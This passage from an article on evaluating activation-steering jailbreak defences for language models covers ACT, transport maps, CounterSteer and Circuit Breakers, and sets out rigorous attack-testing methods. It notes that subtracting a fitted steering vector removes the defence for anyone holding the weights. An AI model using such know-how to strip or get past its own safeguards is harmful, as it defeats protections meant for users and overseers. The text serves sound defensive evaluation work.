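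Part of ACT's effect resembles a mean shift. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' hidden states on jailbreaks. Adding this vector to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, with few refusals of benign prompts at moderate strength. Subtracting it from the trained model made that model comply again, so someone with the weights could undo the defence. The effect was partial in three of the other four models. Nobody trained an attacker against the vector alone, so the results for ACT don't show that a mean shift would be as robust. Shah and colleagues also didn't test attackers who can compute gradients through the defended model.

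### What a credible evaluation would contain

An evaluation of a transport map should state what access the attacker has and let the attacker use all of it. At the highest level of access, this includes the map, the gate and the fitting data. The attacker should treat the map, gate and model as one system and train afresh against each version of the defence. For comparison, the evaluation should also test a mean shift of well-chosen strength against an attacker with the same budget. Random vectors of the same length as the fitted vector are another useful control. When Russinovich tried them, some reduced ordinary performance more than the fitted vector did, which suggests that much of the lost performance came simply from disturbing the hidden states.

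The results should give the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 tries, with a margin of error. If none of 12 attacks succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to 24%. With 100 attacks, it extends to about 4%. The final test should use new prompts and run only once. An alternative version of Russinovich's CounterSteer won every comparison during development but lost on the final test.

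Someone also has to read at least a sample of the replies. A low limit on output length can cut off a reply before it becomes harmful, and an automatic scorer may count this as a success for the defence. The scorer may also count a harmless reply as a successful attack, since Wertheizer and colleagues found fluent replies that seemed to comply but contained nothing usable. Benign replies need checking too, because in their tests an earlier defence called Circuit Breakers turned 77% of Llama-3's benign replies into gibberish, which a count of refusals would miss.

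For a map with a support gate, the evaluation should report separately how often attacks succeed with the gate open, partly open and closed. If most successful attacks occur with the gate closed, a more accurate map won't stop them.
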